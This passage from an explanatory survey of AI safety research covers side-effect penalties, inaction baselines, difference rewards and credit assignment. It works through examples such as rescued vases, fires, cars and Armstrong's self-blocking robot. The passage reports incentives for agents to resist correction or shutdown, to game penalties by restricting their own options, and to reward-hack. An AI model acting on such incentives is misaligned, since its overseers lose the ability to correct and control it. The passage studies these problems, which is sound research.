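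The third premise depends on how the penalty works, so a designer could change it by giving refunds. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty of this kind, which Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022. At each step, the agent pays

γ · d(new state, its baseline) − d(old state, its baseline)

Without discounting, the agent receives a penalty of 10 when its distance from the baseline rises from 0 to 10, and a reward of 10 when the distance falls back to 0. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from its baseline. With an initial inaction baseline, this gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also the same reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, since both actions bring the final state closer to the baseline.

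Another possibility is to penalise the agent for its plan. Lindner and colleagues criticise rollouts in which the agent does nothing after its action, because a jumping robot in such a rollout can't prepare for its landing. They suggest letting the agent follow its current policy in the rollout. The penalty for opening the door would then be small if the agent was going to close it. But the penalty for rescuing the vase would also be smaller if the agent was going to break it afterwards. Naiff and Goel point out more generally that judging a whole plan over a period amounts to using an initial inaction baseline for that period, which brings offsetting back. The agent might also have a reason to abandon the plan after being penalised for it, a form of time inconsistency.

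Naiff and Goel consider this acceptable if the stretch is short. An agent that opens a door should usually close it soon, but undoing an old change can do harm because people may have made decisions that rely on it. However, the penalty misses effects that arrive after the stretch ends.

### Rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done

Krakovna mainly proposes keeping the initial inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete, as in the rescued vase example. Krakovna argues that this is a fair demand on the designer, because specifying the task includes specifying which effects belong to it.

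Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may outweigh other damage. Suppose a finished dam changes a valley so much that the penalty is 100 per step. The reward for keeping the dam must then exceed 100 per step, so let it be 120. If the dam also floods a village, adding a penalty of 15 per step, the agent still gains 5 per step by building it. The agent would choose an equally quick design that spared the village if there was one. The objection therefore applies mainly where the damage is unavoidable or avoiding it takes time, since the agent loses 20 points for each step of delay.

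Their other two objections are that some tasks have no clear point of completion and that the agent has an incentive to avoid being shut down. A delivery robot, for example, earns a reward for each parcel, so there is no single state of the world that it could be rewarded for maintaining. And if an agent earns 3 points per step for an intact vase, it loses 30 points when it is switched off ten steps early, whereas an agent that has already received a single reward for the rescue loses nothing.

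Lindner and colleagues propose to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would not be allowed to reverse effects of the completed task, but could reverse any others. In the belt example, the vase stays intact because the agent completed the task, so the agent may not break it. In the shopping example, the open door is not a result of reaching the store, so the agent may close it.

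Lindner and colleagues didn't test their proposed rule against interfering with the results of the task. The rule requires both a causal graph and a clear goal state, and they leave its extension to other tasks open. A completed task can also have harmful results, which the rule would stop the agent from correcting. For example, if a rescued vase ends up blocking a fire exit, the agent would not be allowed to move it.

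### Restarting the baseline after each reward

If the designer can't reward the agent for maintaining the result, Krakovna suggests restarting the initial inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The imagined agent does nothing from that moment on. After the rescue, the baseline starts with the vase safely off the belt, so breaking the vase would count as a change. The shopper receives no reward until it reaches the store, so its baseline still starts from the house with the door closed, and it has a reason to close the door.

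This handles both examples correctly. But it works only if rewards are rare and mark real results, so Krakovna excludes "shaping" rewards, which designers add along the way to guide learning. If the car earned a point for every few metres, its baseline would restart while it was already moving towards the pedestrian, and the collision would again be the default outcome. When a task gives a reward at every step, the method reduces to the stepwise baseline, so it doesn't help with tasks that have no clear point of completion.

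Each restart also erases the record of what the agent has done. To catch delayed damage, the designer needs inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end of the episode. These rollouts add a penalty for the damage, but after a restart the agent again has no reason to prevent it.

### Comparing once, at the start

The initial inaction baseline also has a technical drawback. Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but this baseline also depends on how many steps have passed. It therefore lacks the Markov property, which a baseline has if the designer can compute it from the previous state alone. The stepwise baseline has this property.

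For example, an agent standing next to a rescued vase receives a small penalty at step 3, when the vase in the baseline is still on the belt, and a larger one at step 10, when the vase in the baseline is broken. If the agent can't observe the time, the penalty for the same state seems to vary for no reason. Adding the time to the state solves this, but the agent then has to learn a separate value for each state at each time.

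Krakovna offers two other solutions. The designer can pick one state at random from the imagined run and use it as the baseline throughout. Or the designer can calculate a single penalty at the start of the episode by comparing simulations of the agent's whole policy and a policy of doing nothing.

A commenter objected that the single penalty depends on everything the agent will do, so it is no easier to use with standard methods. Krakovna replied that the designer could pick a random number of steps, simulate both policies for that long and compare the two final states. This requires a model that can predict the result of any action, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

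### A reference agent for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed the initial inaction approach into a method based on future tasks. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, and an agent that has broken a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it.

The agent therefore receives an extra reward for still being able to carry out a randomly chosen future task, where each task is to reach some goal state. On its own, this reward leads to interference. In the sushi world, the agent takes the sushi before the person can eat it, because some future tasks involve sushi.

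To prevent this, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then try to reach the goal state, and the extra reward arrives only when both are there. If our agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the future task is worth

γ^max(n, n′)

Suppose the reference agent needs four steps to put flowers in the vase. If our agent needs two, it has to wait for the reference agent, so the task is worth γ⁴, the same as if it needed four. If it needs six, the task is worth only γ⁶, and if it has broken the vase, the task is worth nothing. Once the person has eaten the sushi in the imagined world, the reference agent can never complete a task that requires it, so our agent gains nothing by having kept the sushi.

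The researchers define an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the extra reward left, some policy earns more than doing nothing. They prove that no such policy exists in a deterministic world. Because max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no policy can earn more than γ^n′ at any step, and an agent that does nothing earns exactly that because it is always in the same state as the reference agent.

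The proof fails when chance is involved. Suppose a person walks into the room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase, and consider a future task that needs the vase. If the simulation draws random events separately for the agent and the reference agent, and the agent does nothing, both have an intact vase in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Keeping the person out raises this to 90%, so the agent has a reason to interfere. If both agents face the same random events, the figure is 90% whether or not the agent interferes. Krakovna and colleagues recommend using the same random events for both agents but don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

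The method was tested in five grid worlds. The table's sushi column shows how often the agent interfered per episode. The other columns show side effects per episode: breaking a vase on the shortest path, pushing a box into a corner, or getting boxes stuck while collecting two or three coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
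| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reference agent removed nearly all interference without causing more side effects. The neural network, which estimates how easily the agent can reach each goal, made it feasible to use the largest world but was less reliable. The researchers tuned β without a hidden safety score by choosing the largest value that still let the agent complete its task.

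However, none of the five worlds contains a delayed effect that the agent has to prevent. The door example is the researchers' main reason for running the baseline from the start of the episode, but they analysed it only on paper. In a deterministic world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline, so it also permits unwanted offsetting. The researchers again rely on the task reward to prevent this.

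### Later work

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, start from a designer who will reveal the true goal at some unknown time. If the chance of this is p at each step, they prove that the best policy until then maximises

average reward of s − p/(1 − p) · average of [V(s after doing nothing since the start) − V(s)]

The averages are over the designer's possible goals, and V is the highest return the agent could earn for each goal. If the designer expects to correct the agent after 20 steps on average, p is 0.05 and the weight on the second term is about 0.053. Designers can therefore calculate β from the theory instead of finding it by trial and error.

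The second term is a signed difference, although it resembles a penalty with an initial inaction baseline. Its baseline therefore doesn't affect which policy is best, just as a fixed default action doesn't in a difference reward. This helps discourage offsetting. An intact vase usually leaves more goals within reach than a broken one, so the agent has a reason both to close the door and to leave the rescued vase alone.

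But a baseline that has no influence can't prevent interference either. By the same reasoning, the agent would take the sushi, since this keeps more options open. More seriously, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent that shares its environment with people may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current goal.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues (2022) reward an agent partly for the future returns that others in its environment can expect. Such an agent would have a reason to close the door if someone wanted the vase. But it would need an estimate of what other people want, and side-effect penalties are attractive largely because designers don't have to specify this.

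None of this work gives a general answer to the three objections of Lindner and colleagues, and Naiff and Goel still listed offsetting as a problem in 2023. Most recent methods keep the one-step comparison. Tong and colleagues chose it because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly or penalise doing nothing. Overman and Bayati, who also use a single default action, adjust the penalty's weight during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. In the red-light example, adjusting the weight could keep the car from setting off, but no weight would make it stop at the light.

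## Can an agent gain by changing what it is compared with?

An agent can gain by changing its baseline when the baseline depends on its earlier actions. The robot that dropped a vase from a tower avoided a one-step penalty because letting go made the fall part of the baseline. Adding up difference rewards over several steps creates the same weakness, so a fire crew can earn more by letting a fire grow and fighting it later than by putting it out at once. Two remedies work for difference rewards, but a fixed baseline solves only part of the problem for side-effect penalties.

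### The independence condition

Suppose an agent's reward is the team's return G minus a baseline B, and the agent considers switching from plan x to plan y, where a plan covers everything it does in an episode. Its reward changes by

D(y) − D(x) = [G(y) − G(x)] − [B(y) − B(x)]

This equals the change in the team's return only if B(y) and B(x) are the same, so the baseline must not depend on anything the agent has done in the episode. Wolpert and colleagues state more generally that the reward will be factored whichever function of the other agents' actions the designer subtracts.

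When all agents choose once and simultaneously, an agent cannot affect a baseline that replaces its action with a fixed default. Over several steps, an agent usually can affect a one-step baseline, because only its latest action is replaced and the comparison starts from the current state, which its earlier actions helped to produce.

A side-effect penalty increases with the distance between the actual state and the baseline state. If the agent's actions affect both states, it can reduce the penalty by changing either one. If the baseline is independent of the agent's actions, the agent can't change it, but independence guarantees less here than in a difference reward. The initial inaction baseline is independent, and it still gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids that problem because it depends on what the agent has done.

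### A three-step fire

A crew has three steps to deal with a fire that starts small. A small fire left alone for a step burns one cell and becomes large. A large fire burns four cells in each step it is left alone. The crew can put out a small fire for good or hold it back so that it stays small. It can hold back a large fire but can't put it out. Either action stops the burning for that step.

The team's return is minus the number of cells burned, so never acting gives −(1 + 4 + 4) = −9. The one-step difference reward is the number of cells that the crew's treatment saves in that step.

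| Plan | Team return | Reward in step 1 | Reward in step 2 | Reward in step 3 | Sum of one-step rewards | Return minus return from never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the fire out at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Hold it back in every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Let it grow, then hold it back | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Letting the fire grow is the only plan in which anything burns, yet it has the highest sum. Each entry is correct for its own step, since the crew does save four cells in step 2. But the fire threatens four cells only because the crew left it alone in step 1.

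The sum of the one-step rewards is the team's return minus the sum of the one-step baselines. The baselines add up to −1 if the crew puts the fire out at once and to −9 if it lets the fire grow. Letting the fire grow lowers the team's return by 1 and the sum of the baselines by 8, so the crew's total reward rises by 7.

If the designer compares the whole episode with never acting, the baseline is −9 for every plan. The scores are then 9, 9 and 8, which differ by the same amounts as the team's returns.

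Discounting later rewards helps only if the discount is extreme. With a discount factor of 0.9, putting the fire out at once earns 1, holding it back earns 2.71 and letting it grow earns 6.84. Letting it grow earns less than putting it out at once only when the factor is below about 0.21. With a factor of zero, the crew treats the fire immediately, but it has no reason to prefer putting the fire out to holding it back, or to walk towards a fire it can't reach in the current step.

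Moghaddasi's wildfire agents learned from one-step difference rewards that the algorithm summed over time, so they could in principle have gained by changing what they were compared with. They still lost less to fire than agents trained on the team reward. The incentive can therefore exist without dominating what agents learn, but a designer can't rely on that.

### When one-step rewards are safe

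In the bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer also rewarded agents separately for each week. They say that maximising such rewards maximises the world utility as a whole "under some mild assumptions". Since their agents quickly reached the best possible result with the average action as the default, they concluded that the assumptions held there.

Such assumptions have to exclude cases like the fire, where a bad first step makes every later step more dangerous and so raises the reward for treating it. At the bar, enjoyment depends only on that week's attendance. A bad week may affect what agents learn, but it doesn't make the next week's crowd more harmful.

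Unlike the one-step baselines in the fire example, potential-based reward shaping gives agents extra rewards whose intermediate terms cancel over time. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that this shaping doesn't alter a system's Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices from which no agent gains by switching alone.

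### Clamping everything the agent affects

Wolpert and Tumer's general solution is to replace everything that an agent's choice affects, and not only the choice itself. Take a record of the state of every agent at every step. The effect set of an agent's choice at time τ contains all the entries in the record that would change if the agent's state at τ changed. The agent's reward is

G(record) − G(record with every entry in the effect set clamped to a fixed value)

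Wolpert and Tumer prove that this reward is factored however the system behaves. After clamping, the record contains fixed values and entries that the agent's choice can't influence, so the subtracted term doesn't depend on that choice. Any change in the agent's reward therefore comes from the team's return.

Suppose a second fire, out of the crew's reach, burns anywhere from 0 to 100 cells. The crew chooses a plan at the start, and the effect set of that choice is the burning in the first fire during all three steps. If the designer clamps these entries to zero, the baseline is minus the number of cells the second fire burns, and the crew's reward is 0, 0 or −1, depending on its plan. If the designer clamps them to 1, 4 and 4 instead, the rewards are 9, 9 and 8. Both versions remove the noise from the second fire and rank the plans correctly.

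The effect set must not depend on the agent's choice either, or the agent could influence the baseline by changing which entries the designer clamps. In their paper on the bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by including in the set everything the agent could affect in any possible history.

A large effect set makes the method less useful. If other crews watch the first fire and leave the second one to help, their actions belong in the set, and so does the burning in the second fire. Little is then left to subtract, so the crew's reward is almost the same as the team reward and nearly as noisy. Wolpert and Tumer therefore expect the biggest advantage when the clamped entries are a small part of the system.

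In practice, designers have to estimate what the agent affects. If they leave out something it affects, the reward is no longer exactly factored, whereas including something it doesn't affect slows learning but generally keeps the goal correct. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out minor effects on purpose, because including them would add more noise than useful information.

In Wolpert and Tumer's network experiments, the effect set for a router's decision was wrong in two ways. Packets entered the network in waves, and the set included all traffic to the same destination in the same wave, even traffic that had moved before the decision. It also left out how other routers might react to changes in congestion. Wolpert and Tumer call the estimate "rather poor", but the cost per packet was still up to 32% higher when every router chose the shortest path for its own packets than when routers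 used Wolpert and Tumer's approach. A rough effect set can therefore be good enough, at least when the missing effects are small.

### One agent as a team of decisions

Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, apply the same idea to a single agent acting over many steps. They treat an agent moving through a grid as a team of decision-makers, one for each square, which chooses the direction the agent takes when leaving that square. The default action ends the journey, so the agent earns nothing afterwards.

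In the example, the agent's path brings eight rewards. If the default replaces the decision at the third square on the path, only the first two rewards remain, so the difference reward for that decision is the sum of the other six. Each decision gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, as in the standard method called Monte Carlo estimation.

If a decision-maker can't observe what happens later and the designer leaves out the later rewards, the decision-maker's difference reward includes only the immediate reward. Agogino and Tumer point out that this is the same as discounting the future completely. Anyone working with a single agent would recognise that as a mistake, but it is easier to overlook in a complicated team.

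Their result doesn't carry over directly to teams that act over many steps. When one member stops, the others continue to earn rewards, and how much they earn depends on the system. The designer therefore has to work out how the rest of the team would have done, which is what clamping was meant to avoid.

### Using the comparison as a gradient baseline

The other remedy is to keep the comparison out of the reward and use it only to reduce noise in the training updates. In COMA, the subtracted average depends on the current state, which earlier actions helped to produce. This is harmless because the program uses that average only to update the probabilities of the current action, not those of earlier actions.

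To see the difference in the fire example, suppose the crew is still learning. It is equally likely to put out a small fire, hold it back or leave it alone, and it holds back a large fire half the time. The table shows the credit for each choice in step 1, first with COMA and an exact critic, then with the sum of one-step aristocrat utilities that Castellini and colleagues use.

| Choice in step 1 | Expected return | COMA's credit | Average sum of aristocrat utilities |
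|---|---|---|---|
| Put the fire out | 0 | 2.04 | 0.33 |
| Hold it back | −1.11 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Let it grow | −5 | −2.96 | −0.67 |

Letting the fire grow has an expected return of −5 because it burns one cell now and an average of two in each later step. Holding the fire back has an expected return of −1.11 because the crew may leave it alone later. COMA subtracts the average of the three returns, −2.04, from each return, so the differences between them stay the same.

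If the crew lets the fire grow and then holds it back in step 2, COMA gives the crew a credit of 2 for holding it back. This credit is high because the fire is large, but the program doesn't add it to the credit for step 1, so the crew learns to fight large fires without learning to create them.

With the sum of aristocrat utilities, later terms average zero, so the crew gets the same credit for putting the fire out as for holding it back, and doesn't learn that putting it out is safer. The crew still learns not to leave a small fire alone, because that burns a cell immediately.

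### What the convergence proof assumes

Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that training on the sum of aristocrat utilities converges to a local optimum. They first argue in a lemma that using the sum is equivalent to subtracting an unbiased gradient baseline from the ordinary return. Their theorem then applies an existing convergence result for ordinary returns, under the usual conditions on how the program represents the policy.

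The proof breaks down at the lemma because the current action can change the later averages in the subtracted sum. A corollary extends the lemma to a learned reward network by repeating the same step, so it fails too.

The proof does hold if the agent's action has no effect on later states. It would also hold in general if the designer subtracted only the average for the current step and left all later rewards unchanged:

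signal at step t = return from step t onward − average reward at step t over the agent's own actions

In the fire example, this gives an average credit of 0.33 for putting the fire out, −0.78 for holding it back and −4.67 for letting it grow. These credits differ by the same amounts as the expected returns. But they are noisier, because nothing offsets the variation in later rewards.

Castellini and colleagues also write that a sequence of actions that improves the summed difference rewards improves the global return, but this is false. With the crew's policy from the table, putting the fire out at once earns a sum of 0.33, holding it back three times earns 1, and letting it grow and then holding it back twice earns 3.33. The sums again rank the three plans in the wrong order. On average, though, runs in which the crew fails to hold back the large fire offset the high score, so the expected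 update doesn't reinforce letting it grow.

### When later agents react to the first

Teams whose members act one after another can break the independence condition even if each acts only once. Suppose one language model writes a plan, and another reads it and writes a program. The program works 80% of the time with a good plan and 40% of the time with a bad one. The first model writes good and bad plans equally often.

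If the designer builds the baseline by replacing the plan but keeping the finished program, the test result doesn't change, even though the program depends on the plan being judged. The difference is zero for both plans, so the first model gets no credit for helping the second.

In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) adapt the aristocrat utility to such teams. An agent's baseline may depend only on what came before its turn, and it averages over the agent's possible actions and the later agents' responses to them. In the example, the baseline is a success rate of 60%, so a good plan earns an average credit of 20 percentage points and a bad plan earns −20. The researchers prove that this baseline gives the agent the smallest average squared credit of any baseline that depends only on earlier actions.

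Their method fits a model that splits the team reward into one part for each agent. It then samples the later agents' responses to the alternatives and scores them with the model, which avoids rerunning the task. On a set of Python programming tasks, this reduced regret during training (roughly, how far the team fell short of the best result) by 61% compared with a method that gave every agent the same reward. The basic model assumes that the agents' contributions add together, so it can misjudge actions that are useful only in combination. Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of agents can help.

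They deliberately leave out state changes between steps and leave tasks with such changes to later work. Their method therefore handles a chain of agents that each act once, but not yet a crew that returns to the same fire.

### A robot that blocks its own path

A side-effect penalty can also give an agent an incentive to change the comparison by restricting its own future choices. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Stuart Armstrong argued that the stepwise inaction baseline makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward to restrict those choices.

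Armstrong's robot moves on a grid and earns a reward of r the first time it steps on a blue button. The penalty is attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, which is worth p the first time the robot steps on a red button. The robot doesn't want to press the red button, but it pays for any change in how easily it could. If a move takes it from n steps away to m steps away, the penalty is

p · |γⁿ − γᵐ|

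The robot starts seven steps from the red button, and both routes to the blue button end seven steps from the red one. The direct route takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red button. A detour takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button. Most terms cancel when the robot adds up its penalties, leaving 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) for the direct route and 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for the detour.

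Now suppose the robot can first block itself from moving south for n turns, and that doing so takes no time. The red button lies to the south, so the earliest the robot could press it is n + 3 turns from now. The robot therefore incurs a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) once. It can then walk straight past the red button without further penalty, because it is equally unable to press the button soon whether it moves or stands still.

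The table shows the results for γ = 0.9, r = 2 and p = 1. Armstrong assumed a block of more than 30 turns, and the last row adds a shorter one.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Take the direct route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Block south for 31 turns, then take the direct route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Block south for 12 turns, then take the direct route | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

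The robot takes the same eight steps with or without a block, but the block lowers its penalty. It would give up as much as 0.23 in reward for the 12-turn block, so someone who controlled the block could get the robot to give up reward for something that doesn't change where it goes. People usually restrict their future choices to resist a temptation, but this robot blocks a move south that it would make only in the imagined alternatives used to calculate the penalty.

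Armstrong says that the long block always beats the direct route, but his formulas don't support this for every discount factor. When γ is above about 0.91, the 31-turn block has a higher penalty than the direct route. At γ = 0.99, for example, the block's penalty is 0.22 and the direct route's is 0.08. His argument does hold for the shorter block, which lasts 12 turns, just long enough to cover the walk. Its penalty is lower than the direct route's at every discount factor below 1.

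Whether this behaviour counts as inconsistent depends partly on how the designer describes the world. If the state records whether the robot has blocked itself, the penalty is an ordinary function of states and actions, and the robot is consistently maximising its total reward. The behaviour is still a problem, because the designer wanted the robot to affect its surroundings less, not to disable its own movements.

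### Why a fixed baseline is only a partial answer

With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the real robot is compared with an imagined one that stays where it started, seven steps from the red button. The real robot can't change this reference point. When it is n steps from the button, its penalty is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| on every turn, however it got there.

However, Armstrong shows that the robot would still gain by restricting itself. With the numbers above, the direct route now incurs a penalty of 0.94 for a reward of only 0.86, so the robot stays put. If it could easily ensure that it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns, it could walk to the blue button without penalty and keep the full 0.86.

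A fixed baseline thus prevents the robot from moving the reference point, but the robot can still change the ability that the penalty measures. This second problem comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on what the robot itself could achieve, so it changes when the robot blocks its own movements, whereas a count of broken vases wouldn't.

In the comments on the post, Turner agreed that the other baselines could also cause time-inconsistency. If reaching the main goal also makes the auxiliary goal easier, the agent will accept a small loss to limit its later abilities. Turner added that this is sometimes good, because the agent may then gain narrow, specialised power instead of general power. The objection is therefore strongest when the restriction changes only the measurement, as in Armstrong's example, where the robot walks the same route either way.

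Turner also corrected Armstrong's claim that an inaction rollout of length l multiplies the penalty by γˡ. Turner replied that there is no extra discount, because the method compares the best value the agent could obtain after acting and then waiting with the best value after waiting for the same total time. Turner said the correction doesn't affect the conclusion. Rollouts also don't remove the incentive. If the robot extends its block by the length of the rollout, it still can't move south when the comparison takes place, and it reduces its penalty by as much as before.

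Another commenter considered time-inconsistency a key problem for impact measures in general. They thought solving it would help with a related weakness, that a penalty may not count effects an agent causes through delegation.

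## What should the default be when doing nothing is unsafe?

When doing nothing is dangerous, a side-effect penalty needs a default policy that keeps the situation under control, such as steering a moving car along the road. But designers have to decide what that policy does, and a general penalty is appealing because it spares them such decisions. An alternative is to keep the agent near situations that a trusted policy reaches, but this works only if a competent policy already exists.

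### A car on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise inaction baseline always contains a crash. A crash would also spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

Suppose a wrecked car counts for 100 and spilt coffee for 1, and doing nothing at a bend causes both immediately. The table shows the penalty for three ways of taking the bend.

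| Action at the bend | Default: no-op, only losses count | Default: no-op, all changes count | Default: follow the road, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer smoothly | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Steer sharply and spill the coffee | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 | 101 |

If the default is a no-op and the penalty counts only losses, all three actions get the same penalty. If it counts all changes, smooth steering gets the largest penalty because its outcome differs most from the crash. If the default is following the road, the penalties match the damage.

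Often the crash comes a few steps after the missed turn, so the designer needs inaction rollouts to detect it. According to a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, rollouts can then penalise the agent repeatedly for turning the wheel. For example, the bends might be five steps apart, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty that counts all changes, including improvements. If the agent turns and then does nothing, the car survives for five more steps, until the next bend. This raises the rollout value of an intact car from 0 to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, and the agent is penalised for the difference. After 20 bends without a crash, the total penalty is equivalent to that for wrecking 8.2 cars.

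The initial inaction baseline avoids these repeated penalties if the car was parked when the agent started, because the imagined car stays parked. But Lindner and colleagues note that the agent might take over from a human while the car is moving, and then the imagined car crashes under this baseline too. They consider safe baselines for continuous control an open problem, which researchers must solve before they can use side-effect penalties for tasks like driving.

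Some tasks have no null action. A chess program has to move on its turn, and a steering wheel is always at some angle. No-ops are "not always available or meaningful", according to a Future of Life Institute article on relative reachability. SAFE, Huang's method for simulated cars, dealt with this by drawing the default from past actions.

A random action is another possible substitute. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that researchers often score agents using random behaviour as the zero point. An agent acting at random would change little in the building game Minecraft, but random actions could do great damage in other environments, and on a winding road they are no safer than doing nothing.

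### When every action changes everything

A safer default doesn't help in a chaotic world, where even trivial actions have large effects. If a robot's movements eventually change the weather, almost any other action leads to different weather than the default does. The penalty then pushes the agent to copy the default, whatever it is.

Lindner and colleagues point out that this gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they can foresee more of the differences. Limiting their foresight would be a poor remedy, since an agent needs it to avoid real side effects. Describing the world in less detail, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, helps only partly, because chaotic effects can show up in coarse features such as the weather, and a capable agent may need to change the features it uses.

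The problem is less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have unpredictable effects, because the agent can avoid those actions and still do most tasks.

Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead of single histories, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the robot's movements change which days are rainy but not how many. If the designer compares an actual day with the same day in an imagined history, the weather will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The chance of rain is 30% in both cases, so comparing probabilities gives a difference of zero. An action that raises the chance of a flood from 1% to 5% still produces a difference of 4 percentage points.

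Giving both histories the same random events worked well in the wildfire simulator, but it wouldn't solve the problem here, because the same events produce different weather once a small difference has had time to grow. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that used probabilities in this way.

### What would happen and what ought to happen

In the comments on Krakovna's post about the red light, a reader asked whether the baseline should have a value, since the default outcome may be what should happen or may be a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, whether or not that is good. Its purpose is to prevent interference, and specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment.

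The reader then suggested comparing both options with the current state, because killing someone changes it more than braking does. Turner liked this baseline but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down. A running agent would lose nearly all its options if it let someone switch it off, so the penalty for allowing this would be large.

The no-op baseline on a winding road fits Krakovna's description, since the car really would crash if the agent did nothing. But we learn little about whether the agent drove well by comparing its driving with a crash. Each substitute for the no-op improves on it by adding a standard of good driving, and the substitutes differ mainly in where that standard comes from.

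### Writing or training a safe default

The designer sets the standard when writing a default policy by hand. Such a policy can solve problems that the inaction baselines can't. In the example of the car approaching a pedestrian at a red light, the default policy could be to drive on but brake for people, in both the baseline and the rollouts. Setting off would then incur no penalty, because the imagined car would stop at the light. Running the light would incur the penalty of 10 and stopping would incur none, so the agent would have a reason to brake.

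A default policy that closes doors behind it and leaves rescued vases alone would likewise discourage the agent from leaving the door open and from putting the vase back on the belt. It gets these cases right because its designer already knew the right behaviour in each, but this means the designer has to anticipate what the agent will meet. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road as a better default for the car but say such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that writing one from expert knowledge takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

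In another comment on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to replace the no-op as the default in every state. This policy would capture "what should happen normally", and the agent would then improve on it without straying too far. He offered the idea without an experiment.

If the designer trains the simpler policy on the task reward alone, it will break a vase on the shortest path, just as the original agent did. The broken vase is then part of the baseline, so the agent can break it without penalty. Training the policy to imitate careful people would avoid this, but the baseline would then reflect what those people normally do, which is a good standard only to the extent that they behave well. The agent would not be penalised for any damage they routinely cause.

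### Human expectations and human control

Most people would say that an ordinary driver has little impact on other road users, while one who falls asleep at the wheel has a lot. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the opposite answer because it compares each driver with one who has suddenly lost consciousness, so anyone driving normally has an enormous impact by not causing a pile-up. The initial inaction baseline compares the other drivers with ones who never left home, so each has an impact by taking up space on a road that would otherwise be empty.

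A baseline of what people expected the agent to do gives the intuitive answer in both cases. It describes what people call an impact well, but it is hard to turn into a penalty. The designer would have to find out what people expected, which is subjective and sometimes unclear even to the people themselves. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel they should have expected it.

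People's expectations also adapt to what an agent does. If it spills the coffee on every trip, its passengers will come to expect it, and the spills will stop counting. This happens when "expect" means "predict", but the word can also mean "require", as when parents expect a teenager to tidy a room that they predict will stay messy. A baseline built on that second meaning wouldn't adapt to the agent's bad habits in the same way, but people would again have to state what ought to happen.

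If the default is to hand control to a human, designers don't have to state a standard in advance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses Vanessa Kosoy's 2021 proposal for agents that can pass any decision to a human, in which the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always defers. This baseline is a value for judging performance, but a side-effect penalty could use the same default policy and compare the world with one in which the human made the decision.

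This default describes what would happen under human control, so it is only as safe as the human. It also needs a person who can act in time. If a driver who isn't watching the road needs ten seconds to take over, handing over won't prevent a collision that is eight seconds away. To calculate the baseline without handing over, the designer needs a model of what the person would have done.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the value of the world if no one deploys the agent as its baseline. This can differ greatly from the value of a no-op, since a person might be driving if the agent weren't there. The paper therefore defines separate rules for how the world without the agent moves from one state to the next. In its grid-world example, that world is worth about 7.8, of which 3.7 comes from people continuing to improve things. A baseline that froze the world in its current state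 would leave out that 3.7.

### Staying where a trusted policy goes

The defaults above are used to compare outcomes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead compare how often two policies visit each situation. They study reward hacking, in which an agent does well on the reward its designer wrote (the proxy) but badly on what the designer wanted (the true reward).

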